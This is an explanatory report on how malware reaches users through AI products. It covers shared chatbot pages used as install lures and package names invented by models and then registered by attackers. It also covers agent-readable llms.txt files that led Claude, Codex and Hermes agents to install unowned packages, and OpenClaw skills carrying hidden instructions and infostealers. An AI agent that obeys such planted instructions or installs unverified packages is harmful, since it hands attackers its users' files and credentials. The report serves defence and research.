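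| Campaign | How people got there | Who it was aimed at | What it installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk-space guide, December 2025 | High Google result, then a shared ChatGPT or Grok chat | Mac users short of storage | AMOS infostealer |
| Atlas guide, December 2025 | Google ad, then a shared ChatGPT chat | Mac users who wanted the new browser | AMOS and a backdoor |
| Claude guides, May and June 2026 | Google ad, then a shared Claude chat | Mac users looking for Claude, especially developers | MacSync infostealer |
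| Claude Artifact, July 2026 | Bing search, then a published Artifact | People who wanted Claude's desktop app | RAT |
| Plus 5.6, September 2026 | Google ad, then a custom GPT and a fake security check | Windows users looking for ChatGPT | RAT |

All of these campaigns except the disk-space guide targeted people trying to reach or install an AI product. These people expect to land on an AI company's website, so the genuine address reassures them even more. Many are probably also new to these tools and don't know what an official page looks like.

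### How the platforms responded

The companies mostly removed pages after somebody reported them. According to Engadget, Google's results still included the ChatGPT link from the December case at least half a day after Huntress published its findings, though the link later disappeared. OpenAI had taken down Plus 5.6 by September 25. Two days later, researchers found another custom GPT from the same campaign. When Zorz checked it at the end of the month, it was still online but no longer led to the fake check.

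Anthropic banned the accounts behind the Claude chats that Trend Micro reported, disabled the chats, and said it was adding more protections against abuse of the share feature. It had also removed the malicious Artifact by July 22. But Anthropic didn't control the site that supplied the malware, and Huntress kept seeing incidents connected to that site through August.

Removing malicious shared chats is worthwhile but slow compared with the attacks. Huntress says these campaigns often last only hours or days, and creating another shared chat takes a few minutes. Trend Micro counted at least 45 malicious Claude chats in the week or so after the operation moved to Claude's site, and at least 61 in the weeks that followed.

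Labels are there from the moment a page is published, but they work only if the reader heeds them. Every published Artifact carries a notice that its content is "user-generated and unverified". The notice is accurate, but it also appears on harmless charts and games, so it gives readers no particular reason to distrust a download page.

Trend Micro proposes that Anthropic look for shared chats that contain terminal commands or download instructions and that receive visitors from paid ads. Combining these signals seems more promising than using either alone. Many legitimate chats contain commands, so blocking them all would be unreasonable, but few people with good intentions would pay Google to advertise one. Google could run a similar check, and Trend Micro asks it to verify advertisers more strictly when their ads lead to shared chats.

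The most reliable precaution for users is to avoid reaching chatbot pages through a search engine, the route these attackers depend on. Someone who wants to ask ChatGPT a question can type its address or use a bookmark, and Huntress recommends an ad blocker to reduce exposure to sponsored results. Neither step requires understanding commands. An ad blocker might not have helped the person with the full disk, though, if the attackers had got their page to the top of Google without paying for an ad.

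## Package names that AI models invent

An AI model can answer an ordinary question by recommending a package that doesn't exist, which researchers call a hallucinated package name. If an attacker has spotted the mistake and registered the name, the suggested install command downloads the attacker's code. The attacker doesn't have to bring people to a prepared page, as the criminals who planted instructions on the websites of ChatGPT and Claude did. This attack is called slopsquatting, a play on typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a misspelling of a popular package's name and waits for somebody to mistype it.

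### How a model arrives at a false name

A language model produces a package name the same way as the rest of its answer, by predicting what text is likely to come next. It doesn't look the name up unless it has a search tool and uses it. Real package names follow conventions, so a model trained on thousands of them can easily produce a new one that looks right.

A model can invent a package name when no real package fits the request. *What is Slopsquatting?*, an article by Durnas for the security company Aikido, describes a colleague who asked an AI to connect a JavaScript program to an uncommon database. The job was possible, but there was no obvious package for it, so the model made some up. In other cases the model starts from a real package name and gets it slightly wrong, for instance by merging two names or giving a JavaScript package's name to someone working in Python.

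An invented package name can look convincing. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) describes a request to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a tool to draw a database diagram. The model suggested a package called @dbml/sql-to-dbml and included a link to its npm page, but npm has no such package.

A user who tries to install a package like this loses only a few minutes. The installer looks up the name in the registry, finds no such package, and stops with an error.

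The danger starts when someone registers the name. Anyone with an email address can do so for free, and Churilov notes that neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads. The same command then downloads whatever that person uploaded. The uploaded code may run as soon as it is installed, and the user sees a successful installation.

Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, showed in early 2024 that people would install such a package. Models kept suggesting a wrong, shortened name for a tool from the AI company Hugging Face, so Lanyado uploaded an empty package under that name. According to Durnas, it had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and the Chinese technology company Alibaba had copied the wrong command into the instructions for one of its public projects. Hugging Face's tools are very popular, so most invented names would attract far fewer people.

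### The 2025 baseline

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues presented the first large study of invented package names at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, and they summarise it in the article *Package Hallucinations* (2025). They used 16 models, all released by mid-2024, to generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. About half of the requests were popular questions from Stack Overflow, and an AI wrote the rest from descriptions of real packages.

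The researchers collected package names from install commands in the model's answer. They also asked the model which packages its code needed and which would help with the original question, because a user whose code fails with a missing-package error might well ask the same thing. They counted any name that wasn't on the registry's full list as invented.

Nearly one in five results (440,445 of 2.23 million) involved packages that didn't exist, according to UTSA (2025), an announcement from the University of Texas at San Antonio, where the study began. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, which anyone can download and run. Socket, a company that looks for malicious packages, reports that GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%, and two versions of Code Llama had the highest, inventing names in over a third of their outputs.

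A name that a model invents once and never repeats is of little use to an attacker. To see how often invented names recur, the researchers took 500 requests that had produced them and ran each request ten more times. About 45% of the names reappeared every time, and about 60% reappeared at least once. An attacker can find the names that recur by repeating the same request.

The models invented 205,474 different names, and 81% of these were each invented by only one model. An attacker would therefore have had to guess which AI the victims used or register a great many names.

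### The same questions in 2026

In April 2026 Churilov, an independent researcher, put the same questions to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all the figures in the earlier versions. The first three numeric columns give the share of package mentions that were invented, and the last gives the share of answers with at least one invented name.

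| Model | All mentions | Python | JavaScript | Answers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented names per mention but the lowest per answer, mainly because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the requests. Churilov had also set it to do as little reasoning as possible to save money.

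DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, invents package names at about the same rate as its commercial rivals, so the large gap between open and commercial models in 2024 has closed among leading models. But the lowest rate has hardly changed in two years (3.63% now, 3.59% then), which is surprising given how much better models have become at programming. One reason may be that the known remedies have drawbacks. Spracklen and colleagues cut the rate by over 80% by training models further on examples without invented names, but the models' code got noticeably worse.

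The two studies are only roughly comparable. Churilov took names only from install commands and from the lines where a program loads a package, and did not use the follow-up questions. The requests had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make the 2026 rates too low.

The rate of invented names also depends on the type of request. The Stack Overflow questions produced them in 2.3% to 3.1% of mentions, and the AI-written questions in 4.8% to 5.4%. Neither set is much like what an ordinary user would ask. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested coding models that run on a user's own computer and found rates of 0 to 10% on routine tasks, but 40 to 73% on requests designed to provoke invented names. Someone who doesn't know what software exists could easily make the second kind of request by accident.

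#### How Churilov checked the names

Churilov looked up each name in the live registries on November 7 and 8, 2026. Churilov ran two kinds of query on each registry, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted a name as missing only if all four queries failed to find it.

The models had answered in April, though, and somebody could have registered an invented name since then. Churilov therefore compared each package's creation date with the time of the model's answer. If the package was newer than the answer, the model had invented the name and someone had registered it afterwards.

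Applied to the same model answers, these checks lowered every model's rate by about a fifth compared with the earlier versions of the paper. Those versions used package lists from 2025, which lacked anything published later. They also counted many correct Python names as invented, because the name a program uses to load a package can differ from the name used to install it. The image library OpenCV, for example, is installed as opencv-python but loaded as cv2. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the new method removed 296 mentions from the count of invented packages. Of these, 189 were correct names of this kind, 51 belonged to packages that already existed, and 44 were names that no registry would accept.

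#### Names that all five models invent

After these corrections, 104 names remained that all five models had invented, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These names are the most useful to an attacker, since registering one could catch users of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Churilov estimates that a search on this scale costs about $1,160 in fees to the AI companies.

More than half of the 104 names differ from a real package's name by a single character. Churilov suggests that the models learned some of the others from the same tutorials and forum posts, where people often use informal names for packages. If so, one company can't fix the problem in other companies' models by improving its own training.

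### How often someone registers an invented name

Churilov could measure this partly because the list of names that all the models invented was accidentally made public. Churilov had sent it privately to PyPI's security team and Socket on April 29, 2026. The next day, it went into the paper's public online files, where it stayed accessible until November 7. Somebody else's copy is still online.

Because of the mistake, Churilov could compare published names with unpublished ones. If attackers look for published lists of names, they would likely have registered more of the published names than the unpublished ones. Churilov wrote down how the comparison would work before checking the registries.

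Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names that the models had invented: 1 of the 104 published names (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 others (1.1%). A stricter comparison matched published names with unpublished names of similar length and frequency that four of the five models had invented. None of the 87 published names in that comparison had been registered, compared with 2 of the 101 unpublished ones.

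Publishing the list therefore had no detectable effect, but the study could have missed a fairly large one, because it was likely to detect an increase only if the share of registered names had risen from 1% to about 10.5%. The list also wasn't widely known, since the archive containing it had only 20 downloads. A list that circulated among criminals might have a very different effect.

One of the 25 registered packages contained malware, which npm removed. Another was empty, and its publisher described it as a reservation. The one with a published name was also empty. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22. They may not all be attacks, because researchers and security companies sometimes register names to keep them away from attackers, as Lanyado did.

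There is also some evidence from before April 2026. At least 23 package names that the models suggested had once belonged to malware that the registries later removed. Churilov calls such names natural targets, because models go on recommending them after the malware has gone. But npm has replaced the malware with a harmless placeholder for 13 of the 23, and Socket judged that an attacker couldn't exploit a name held this way. The other ten were on PyPI, where the packages are simply gone. It's unclear whether the people who uploaded the malware had AI models in mind, as they may have been hoping that users would mistype the name of a real package.

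Durnas reports the same uncertainty about a malicious npm package called unused-imports. The real package is eslint-plugin-unused-imports, and a model or a person could easily shorten the name. In early February 2026, the malicious package still had 233 downloads a week. npm has since blocked it. Aikido says it can't prove what the attacker intended.

### The odds over twenty package names

Suppose someone builds a small program with an AI's help, and the model mentions 20 packages. In Churilov's data the models mentioned fewer than one package per answer on average, so this would take nearly 30 answers. Suppose also that each mention independently has a 4% chance of naming an invented package.

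Each mention then has a 96% chance of being real. The chance that all 20 are real is 0.96 to the 20th power, or about 44%, so a user with a project of this size has about a 56% chance of encountering at least one invented name.

The user is much less likely to meet an invented name that somebody has registered. At a rate of 4%, twenty mentions include an average of 0.8 invented names. If people register 1.1% of invented names within six months, the average number of registered ones is 0.8 × 0.011, or about 0.009. The chance of meeting at least one is therefore just under 0.9%.

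The chance of encountering malware is lower still, but nobody knows by how much. It would be roughly 1 in 3,000 if the one confirmed case among the 25 were the only malicious one, and the full 0.9% if all 25 were. The user would also have to install the package after the attacker registered it and before the registry removed it.

Invented names probably cluster, so fewer than 56% of users would meet one. A project on an obscure subject may produce several, while one on a common subject produces none. The 1.1% is a share of distinct names, but an attacker would sensibly choose the names that models repeat most often, which would raise the risk. The figure also leaves out every name registered before April 2026. Churilov's method treats any package that existed when the model answered as real, so an invented name that an attacker had already registered would count as a correct answer.

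For one person working on one project, an invented package name will nearly always lead to an error message and nothing worse. An attacker has better odds, because they can register a name for free and wait for one user among millions to install it.

### Invented names in written instructions

An invented name can outlast the chat that produced it. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, found that 237 GitHub repositories referred to an npm package called react-codeshift, which nobody had published. A model had apparently merged the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen says he registered the name on January 14, before anyone else could.

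Durnas traces the name to a single batch of 47 agent skills, instruction files that tell a coding agent how to do particular tasks. An AI had written them, and evidently no one tested them. Other programmers copied the files into their own projects, and someone translated them into Japanese, keeping the false name. Many of the 237 repositories therefore repeat the same mistake.

After Eriksen registered it, the empty package kept getting a couple of downloads a day. Durnas attributes these to AI agents following the instructions, though automated scanners download packages too. The instructions in the files used `npx`, a tool that can download and run a package in one step, so an attacker who had registered the name first wouldn't have needed code that runs during installation.

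People make the same mistake without AI. In July 2025 Eriksen followed the official documentation of a database tool and got an error because the package it named didn't exist. If a stranger had claimed the name, Eriksen explains in *npx Confusion*, npx would have shown the package's name and asked whether to proceed. Eriksen admits, "I would've just hit y. Everyone does." The question would have looked the same whether the package was malware or the real tool.

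In August 2026 researchers at the company Pandex reported a larger version of this problem. Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt, a short guide to the site for AI agents that often includes installation commands. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that the researchers examined these files on 6,214 sites belonging to large companies, defence contractors and technology firms. On 120 of the sites, about 2%, the files pointed to packages or web addresses that nobody owned.

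The researchers registered some of the names and uploaded harmless packages that reported back when installed. The first response came after four minutes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*. The first from a Fortune 500 company came in less than an hour, and a few dozen more followed. Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes agent had all installed the packages. The researchers also found one case where somebody had already done the same thing with real malware.

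AI models invented only some of these references. Others were typing errors, or the names of products that a company had since renamed or abandoned. Whatever the cause, the agent was following a company's own documentation. The two outlets report slightly different numbers of files (8,265 and 8,565), but the difference doesn't affect the result.

The experiment shows that agents will install packages named on an official page. The victims it identified were businesses, but an ordinary user who asks an agent to set up software could be exposed in the same way. That user would have even less reason to read the documentation first.

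### Checking that a package exists

The most obvious precaution, checking that a package exists before installing it, does almost nothing to protect the user. If nobody has registered the invented name, the installation would fail harmlessly anyway, and if an attacker has registered it, the package passes the check.

Spracklen and colleagues call this the "illusion of verification". It affects automatic checks as well as human ones, because a tool that compares the AI's suggestions with the registry's list will approve a malicious package as soon as it is listed. A user who reads about the package may find a professional description, documentation and a GitHub page, all of which the attacker can fake.

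Checking who published the package, and when, is more useful. Durnas gives the example of a package described as an add-on for a well-known tool that lists no maintainer and first appeared last Tuesday. Download counts help less because malicious packages get downloaded too. Raj and Sahu's detector automates this kind of judgement. It first checks that a package exists, then feeds ten features of the package's name and registry record to a classifier, a program trained to separate suspicious packages from normal ones.

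An ordinary user can look up when a package was published and who published it without reading any code, but may not know how to interpret that information. Many useful packages come from one unknown person, and a new package isn't suspicious just because it's new.

An easier check is to ask the AI whether the package exists. When Spracklen and colleagues asked models from 2024 to re-examine the names they had given, ChatGPT and DeepSeek were right about which ones were invented about 80% of the time. A current chatbot may search the web before answering, which should help with names that nobody has registered. If an attacker has registered the name, though, the search could turn up the attacker's documentation.

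It may be more useful to reduce the number of packages. A user can ask the AI for a solution that needs no extra software, or one that uses only what comes with the programming language, which is enough for many small jobs such as renaming files. If an installation fails because a package doesn't exist, the user should be wary of trying one suggested name after another until something installs.

### What registries do

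PyPI and npm both restrict which names people can register, although they designed most of these rules for older problems. npm refuses names that are too similar to those of existing packages. According to Durnas, it has had this protection since typosquatting became a nuisance; an early case, in 2017, was a package that left out the hyphen in a popular package's name. Such a rule can block some invented names that are close to real ones, but not completely new names that don't resemble any existing package's.

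npm also has scopes, which are prefixes that belong to one person or organisation. The name that Gemini invented for the database diagram began with @dbml, a scope where somebody already publishes packages, so an outsider can't register it. Four of the 16 JavaScript names that all five models invented are in a scope like this. Socket judged that an attacker could register the other 12.

PyPI has no scopes, but it prohibits some names and treats certain spellings of a name as the same. Its security team told Churilov that 41 of the names on the original list could still be registered under these rules, but didn't say which ones. Churilov has since corrected the list and asked again, so the current number isn't known.

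Registries could block the invented names that researchers report to them. This seems practical for about a hundred names that every major model produces, and it would remove the names that reach the most people. It would be much harder for the 205,474 names in the study by Spracklen and colleagues, some of which might suit a real package one day. The list would also need regular updates as models change. Researchers also need a way to report the names. Churilov found that npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, and that its support site redirected them to a reward programme for software flaws, which didn't suit a list of names.

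When a registry finds malware in a package, it removes the package, and npm then reserves the name with a placeholder. This protects later users but not those who installed the package before then, though npm's new default of blocking install scripts may protect some of them.

Neither registry checks a new package before making it available. Checks would delay the many people who publish harmless software, and a reviewer would have no grounds to reject an empty package with a plausible name. Its owner could add malware in a later version.

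## Malicious add-ons and tampered packages

The packages in the previous section were dangerous because an AI got their names wrong. An add-on with the right name, from the right store, can still contain malware because its publisher put it there or someone altered the add-on later.

For ordinary users, the most relevant example is OpenClaw, a free AI agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through a messaging app. It can edit files, run shell commands, control a browser and install add-ons for itself. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) reports that OpenClaw received more than 250,000 stars on GitHub within four months of launch, and that a growing share of its users have no technical background.

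### Skills and their setup instructions

OpenClaw's add-ons are skills, the same kind of instruction file that spread the invented name react-codeshift. People share them on a public marketplace called ClawHub. A skill explains a task, such as summarising a video, in plain language and describes when to do it. Some skills also include scripts. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), the agent loads a skill's full text when its description seems useful for the task at hand. The text then becomes part of the agent's instructions.

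Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that nothing isolates a skill from the agent's own powers. A malicious skill can therefore use any files, passwords and logged-in accounts the agent can reach.

Many harmless skills depend on other software, so their documentation often begins with an installation step. The user may do this by hand, or the agent may run the command itself, as the agents in Pandex's experiment did when official web pages pointed them to a package.

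Attackers took advantage of this in early 2026. The security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious, 335 of which seemed to come from a single campaign (*ClawHavoc*, 2026). An OpenClaw agent narrates the report, but a human researcher, Oren Yomtov, validated every finding.

The campaign's skills had professional-looking documentation that listed a "prerequisite". Windows users had to download a program in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't inspect. Mac users had to copy a script from another web page into Terminal. The Mac script installed AMOS, the infostealer from the fake disk-space guide on ChatGPT's site, and the Windows download installed a program that could record what the user typed. Many of the skills were for cryptocurrency traders, but 57 were YouTube tools and 17 were for connecting the agent to services such as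 Gmail and Google Calendar. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), a notice from Thailand's cybersecurity team, compares the method to ClickFix.

The other six skills used different tricks. Two did search a betting market, but each search also gave an attacker control of the computer. A weather skill read the agent's settings file, which can hold the keys to other services, and sent its contents to an attacker. Koi describes what all this malware could do but doesn't report how many people installed it or lost anything.

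### What the audits counted

Koi doesn't define "malicious". For most of its count this probably matters little, since the campaign's skills led to known malware.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, did define "malicious" in their study of two other registries, which collect skills from GitHub automatically. They counted a skill as malicious if it did at least one of six things, such as stealing login details or hiding a function that its description doesn't mention, and if the code pointed to intentional abuse rather than a bug. They searched 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. They ran these in isolated environments containing fake login keys, and 762 did something suspicious. They reviewed those by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious. They may have missed others, because they never ran the skills that matched no pattern.

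Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA, published ClawHub's own verdicts as of May 31. An AI model, nearly always GPT-5.5, had rated 206 skills malicious, 25,504 suspicious and 41,743 clean. "Malicious" includes tools that might not harm the person who installs them but that a marketplace may ban anyway, such as one that promoted ways around CAPTCHAs. "Suspicious" means only that someone should review the skill before trusting it. One suspicious skill, a remote control for Roku televisions by a known OpenClaw maintainer, was genuine but had poorly disclosed channels through which it could receive commands.

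| Auditor | Registry and date | Skills checked | Malicious | Basis for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | ClawHub, early February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 (11.9%) | A researcher's review, no stated definition |
| Koi, updated | ClawHub, February 16, 2026 | Over 10,700 | 824 (under 8%) | No stated definition |
| Liu and colleagues | Two other registries, January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 (0.16%) | Harmful behaviour in a test run, with signs of intent |
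| Koc and colleagues | ClawHub, May 31, 2026 | 67,453 | 206 (0.3%) | An AI model's rating |

Koi's first figure is about 75 times that of Liu and colleagues. Unit 42 cites an even higher figure, about 17%, from the security company Bitdefender, which analysed skills from OpenClaw's first weeks. Different methods explain some of the gap, but ClawHub was also small and new when a single campaign flooded it. By May it had grown more than twentyfold and had been blocking malware for months. Koc and colleagues also say they weren't trying to estimate how common malicious skills are.

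These percentages don't measure a user's chance of infection, because an attacker can upload hundreds of near-identical skills that hardly anyone installs. *MalSkillBench* (2026) traces 703 confirmed malicious skills on ClawHub to 50 accounts. A single popular skill could do more damage than all of those. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (August 2026) reports that attackers had cloned existing skills and added code to steal login details later. One family of these clones had 1.7 million downloads, though that isn't a count of victims, since one person or program can download a skill many times.

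### What ClawHub changed

ClawHub is still "open to publishing", according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, so its protections mostly depend on checking what people upload. In February 2026 OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a service that runs files past dozens of antivirus programs, would scan every skill. An AI model also reads the whole skill and summarises what its code does. ClawHub automatically approves skills rated benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans every skill daily in case it has changed. Users can also report a listing, and moderators can hide it or act against the account.

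The announcement called this "not a silver bullet", because a skill that uses ordinary language to make an agent misbehave won't match any known virus. OpenClaw's documentation suggests that users look at a skill's owner, change history and scan result, and "Install only content you understand and trust." An ordinary user can't understand a skill's content well enough to follow that last piece of advice.

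### The Nx build tool

Tampering can also affect people who choose well-established software. Nx is a tool that programmers use to build and test their projects, with about six million installs a week. On August 26, 2025, attackers used a stolen publishing credential to release altered versions of Nx and several related packages on npm under the packages' real names.

According to the maintainers' account in Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the altered packages ran a script as soon as someone installed them. The script searched the computer for sensitive data, tried to use AI tools such as Claude and Gemini if they were installed, and uploaded the results to public pages on GitHub. The maintainers also report in their advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Malicious code in @nx/devkit (npm)* (2025), that the script posted the stolen credentials under the victims' own accounts.

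The altered versions were available for about four hours. According to the timeline in Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, the first public warning came roughly two hours after the first altered version, and npm removed the packages a little over two hours after that.

At the usual rate, people and automated systems would install Nx about 140,000 times in four hours. Many of those installs would have requested an older, safe version, so the number of victims could be far smaller. Strumpflohner doesn't say how many there were. The maintainers did find victims' data on GitHub and alerted the owners. GitHub took the pages offline, but anyone could have copied the data first.

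Strumpflohner says one critical mistake was that anyone who got into the project's trusted code repository could also publish to npm. A person must now approve each release with a second login check, and the project no longer uses the kind of long-lived credential that the attackers stole.

### Amazon's coding extension

A month before the Nx attack, an outsider got malicious code into an official Amazon release of the Amazon Q Developer extension, an AI coding assistant for the code editor VS Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the outsider gained the ability to change the extension's public source code, and Amazon's release process automatically included the change in version 1.84.0.

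The added code ran when the extension started and tried to call Amazon's separate command-line assistant, according to the vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-8217* (2025). Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) describes the code's purpose as deleting the user's files and cloud data. The code failed because of a syntax error, the programming equivalent of a grammatical mistake. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, found that it had changed nothing on customers' systems.

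AWS withdrew the release and replaced it with version 1.85.0. It doesn't say how long the altered version was available or how many people installed it. Anyone who installed it had the malicious code on their computer until they updated.

### Why reading the commands would not have been enough

A user who could read commands might have refused to run the script in the ClawHub campaign, which concealed where it was downloading from. In the other cases, users had nothing suspicious to read. The command to install Nx was the same during those four hours as on the day before. Some Nx users didn't type a command, because the project's own VS Code extension installed the altered versions automatically, according to Safety's timeline. Amazon's altered extension arrived as an ordinary release, and the backdoor in the betting skills ran when somebody used the search.

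Reading a skill's instructions isn't a fully reliable check either. Liu and colleagues found malicious skills with instructions hidden in comments or invisible characters, so the agent could receive text that the user never saw.

### Signing, scanning, waiting and removal

A digital signature lets a computer check who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. Nx's genuine releases carried a signed record of where they were built, and the maintainers recognised the altered releases partly because they lacked one. npm still installed the unsigned versions, so signing helped the investigation but didn't protect users. A signature probably wouldn't have helped in Amazon's case, because the malicious code was already in the source when Amazon made the release. Signing was still a proposal on ClawHub in the spring, and even with it, a criminal could sign a malicious skill. Users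 would know that two skills came from the same publisher, but not whether to trust that publisher.

Scanning works best against malware that somebody has already seen. Koc and colleagues compared VirusTotal with a program that looks for dangerous patterns in code and with SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool that looks for risky instructions and excessive powers. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills and SkillSpector only 14, but SkillSpector flagged most of the suspicious ones. The researchers conclude that a marketplace needs several kinds of scanner. But users then see a caution on more than a third of all skills, and people who see warnings that often may well stop reading them.

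Attackers also get past scanners. *MalSkills* (2026), an academic study from March, found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries, including ClawHub, that claimed to check for them. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, June 2026) reported another batch, with two infostealers for Macs. *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* (Zahn, November) described a malicious copy of a popular skill that was still on the registry skills.sh after passing three security scans.

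Waiting before installing an update gives other people time to discover problems. Zheng and colleagues advise OpenClaw users to wait three to five days for new features but to install security fixes immediately. Even a one-day wait would have kept the altered Nx versions off a computer, provided the user's software also waited instead of updating automatically. Waiting helps less when malware goes unnoticed for weeks, as can happen when a skill turns malicious after people have come to trust it. It also depends on other people installing the update first, though automatic scanners can do some of the checking.

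Removing malware from a registry protects only later users. After Liu and colleagues reported their findings, ClawHub's competitors took down all 157 malicious skills. But people who had already installed the altered Nx versions had to replace their passwords and keys as well as the package, and they would know to do so only if they had heard about the attack.

### Aegis4All, a checker for OpenClaw users

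Ordinary users can also limit the damage a bad skill could do by changing OpenClaw's settings, if they know which ones to change. Zheng and colleagues built a skill called Aegis4All to help with this. When the user types "safe check", the agent scores its own setup out of 100, checking things including whether the sandbox is on, whether strangers can send it messages and whether it stores keys in readable text. A second command adds safety rules to the agent's standing instructions, such as asking before it deletes anything, and a third shows guides for fixing problems.

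The researchers tested it with ten volunteers who had no professional experience of programming or managing computer systems. Only one had used an autonomous agent before, and only a little. Each person used all three commands, applied fixes and ran the scan again, and filled in a questionnaire before and after.

All ten people ran the scan without help. Six made all the fixes and four made some, and the average score rose from 67.75 to 83.30. The six who made all the fixes were among the seven who said they had a basic understanding of the guides, while the other three found the guides confusing. People could evidently operate the tool but had trouble understanding its advice.

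The score comes from Aegis4All's own checklist, so the increase mainly shows that people could follow its recommendations. The study had no comparison group and didn't test whether the improved setups could withstand a malicious skill. The tool did not move the agent to a separate account with fewer rights, because doing so would have shut the agent down midway. Users have to make this change by hand, although it is one of the researchers' main recommendations.

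Participants also rated their knowledge and attitudes from 1 to 5. The average across eight statements rose from 3.29 to 3.61, but self-rated awareness of the risks fell from 3.80 to 3.60, the only one of the eight to drop. Zheng and colleagues explain that participants had thought they understood the risks fairly well until the process showed them gaps in their knowledge. This is plausible and would be a healthy change, but with ten people, a fall of 0.20 in the average is a total of two points. One participant who started near the top of the scale gave lower answers to seven of the eight statements, so one or two people could account for the whole drop.

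Participants agreed most strongly that the problems the tool reported were real (4.40), and much less that they felt in control of the process (3.30). Their trust was reasonable because the researchers had given them a genuine tool. Someone choosing a checker from ClawHub on their own would find it harder to know which to trust, because the malicious skills that Koi had found there by mid-February included fake security scanners.

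## Apple's warning when text is pasted into Terminal

An ordinary user doesn't have to find or choose a safeguard that comes with the operating system. In March 2026 Apple released macOS 26.4 with three protections against attacks like the one on the person with the full disk, who pasted a criminal's command into Terminal. *Terminal and script protections* explains that criminals have turned to persuading people to run harmful commands because Apple's other defences against malware have improved. For example, 9to5Mac reports that criminals used to tell people to open unsigned apps by right-clicking them, but moved to Terminal when a macOS update blocked this.

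### A warning, a block and a scan

The first protection is a warning headed "Possible malware, Paste blocked". Apple tells the user that scammers often encourage people to paste text into Terminal, and lists websites, chat agents and phone calls among the places where such instructions appear. The user can then click Don't Paste or Paste Anyway. The warning doesn't depend on what the text says, but Apple shows it only when three conditions hold:

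- The user hasn't opened Terminal in more than 30 days.
- macOS finds no common developer tools on the computer, such as Xcode, Apple's software for making apps.
- The text comes from one of certain apps, including popular browsers, Messages, Mail, Preview and common messaging apps.

The warning also doesn't appear in the first 24 hours after someone sets up a new Mac, so that people can configure the computer without interruption.

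The second protection works in any terminal app and monitors what a pasted command does. XProtect, the malware scanner built into macOS, follows the command and any programs it starts. It checks their network connections against a list of known malicious sources and looks for behaviour typical of malware. If it finds either, it blocks the command and notifies the user. MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026) notes that this alert has no Paste Anyway button.

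*ClickFix-Angriff über Reddit* (Chris, 2026) describes a case from September. An advertisement on Reddit led to a fake website for the video service HBO Max, where visitors could copy a command that would supposedly install its app. macOS blocked the command as malware. An attack using a new web address and an unfamiliar program might have got through, since this protection relies on recognising one or the other.

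The third protection scans AppleScript, a language for automating Mac apps, and a related form of JavaScript. macOS compares every such script with known malware before running it, even if it exists only in memory. This matters because the paste warning applies only to Terminal, and attackers can use other apps. *macOS 26.4 Paste Protection* (2026) records that Oakley wrote in April that attackers had begun using Script Editor, the app for writing and running AppleScript.

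### Why Apple warns people who rarely use Terminal

Programmers routinely copy commands from web pages into Terminal, but it is unusual for someone who hasn't opened Terminal in a month to do so, and this is exactly what ClickFix pages instruct visitors to do. In *macOS Tahoe 26.4*, Adam Codega (writing as acodega) argues that a paste by such an infrequent user is a strong enough signal without any analysis of the command.

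Ignoring the text also means that a criminal can't evade the warning by disguising the command, so the encoded address in the disk-space guide would have made no difference. But pasting "hello world" can set off a malware warning too.

Codega reports details that Apple's guide leaves out. The list of monitored apps has 74 entries, and the tools that exempt a user include VS Code. Clicking Paste Anyway once turns the warning off permanently. Clicking Don't Paste keeps it on, but opening Terminal restarts the 30 days, so a person who heeds the warning, closes Terminal and tries again the next day would probably not see it a second time. The security researcher Ferdous Saljooki's instructions for testing the feature, quoted in *macOS 26.4 Paste Protection*, fit this account, because a tester who wants the warning back has to delete both the record of when Terminal last started and the record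 that the user accepted the warning.

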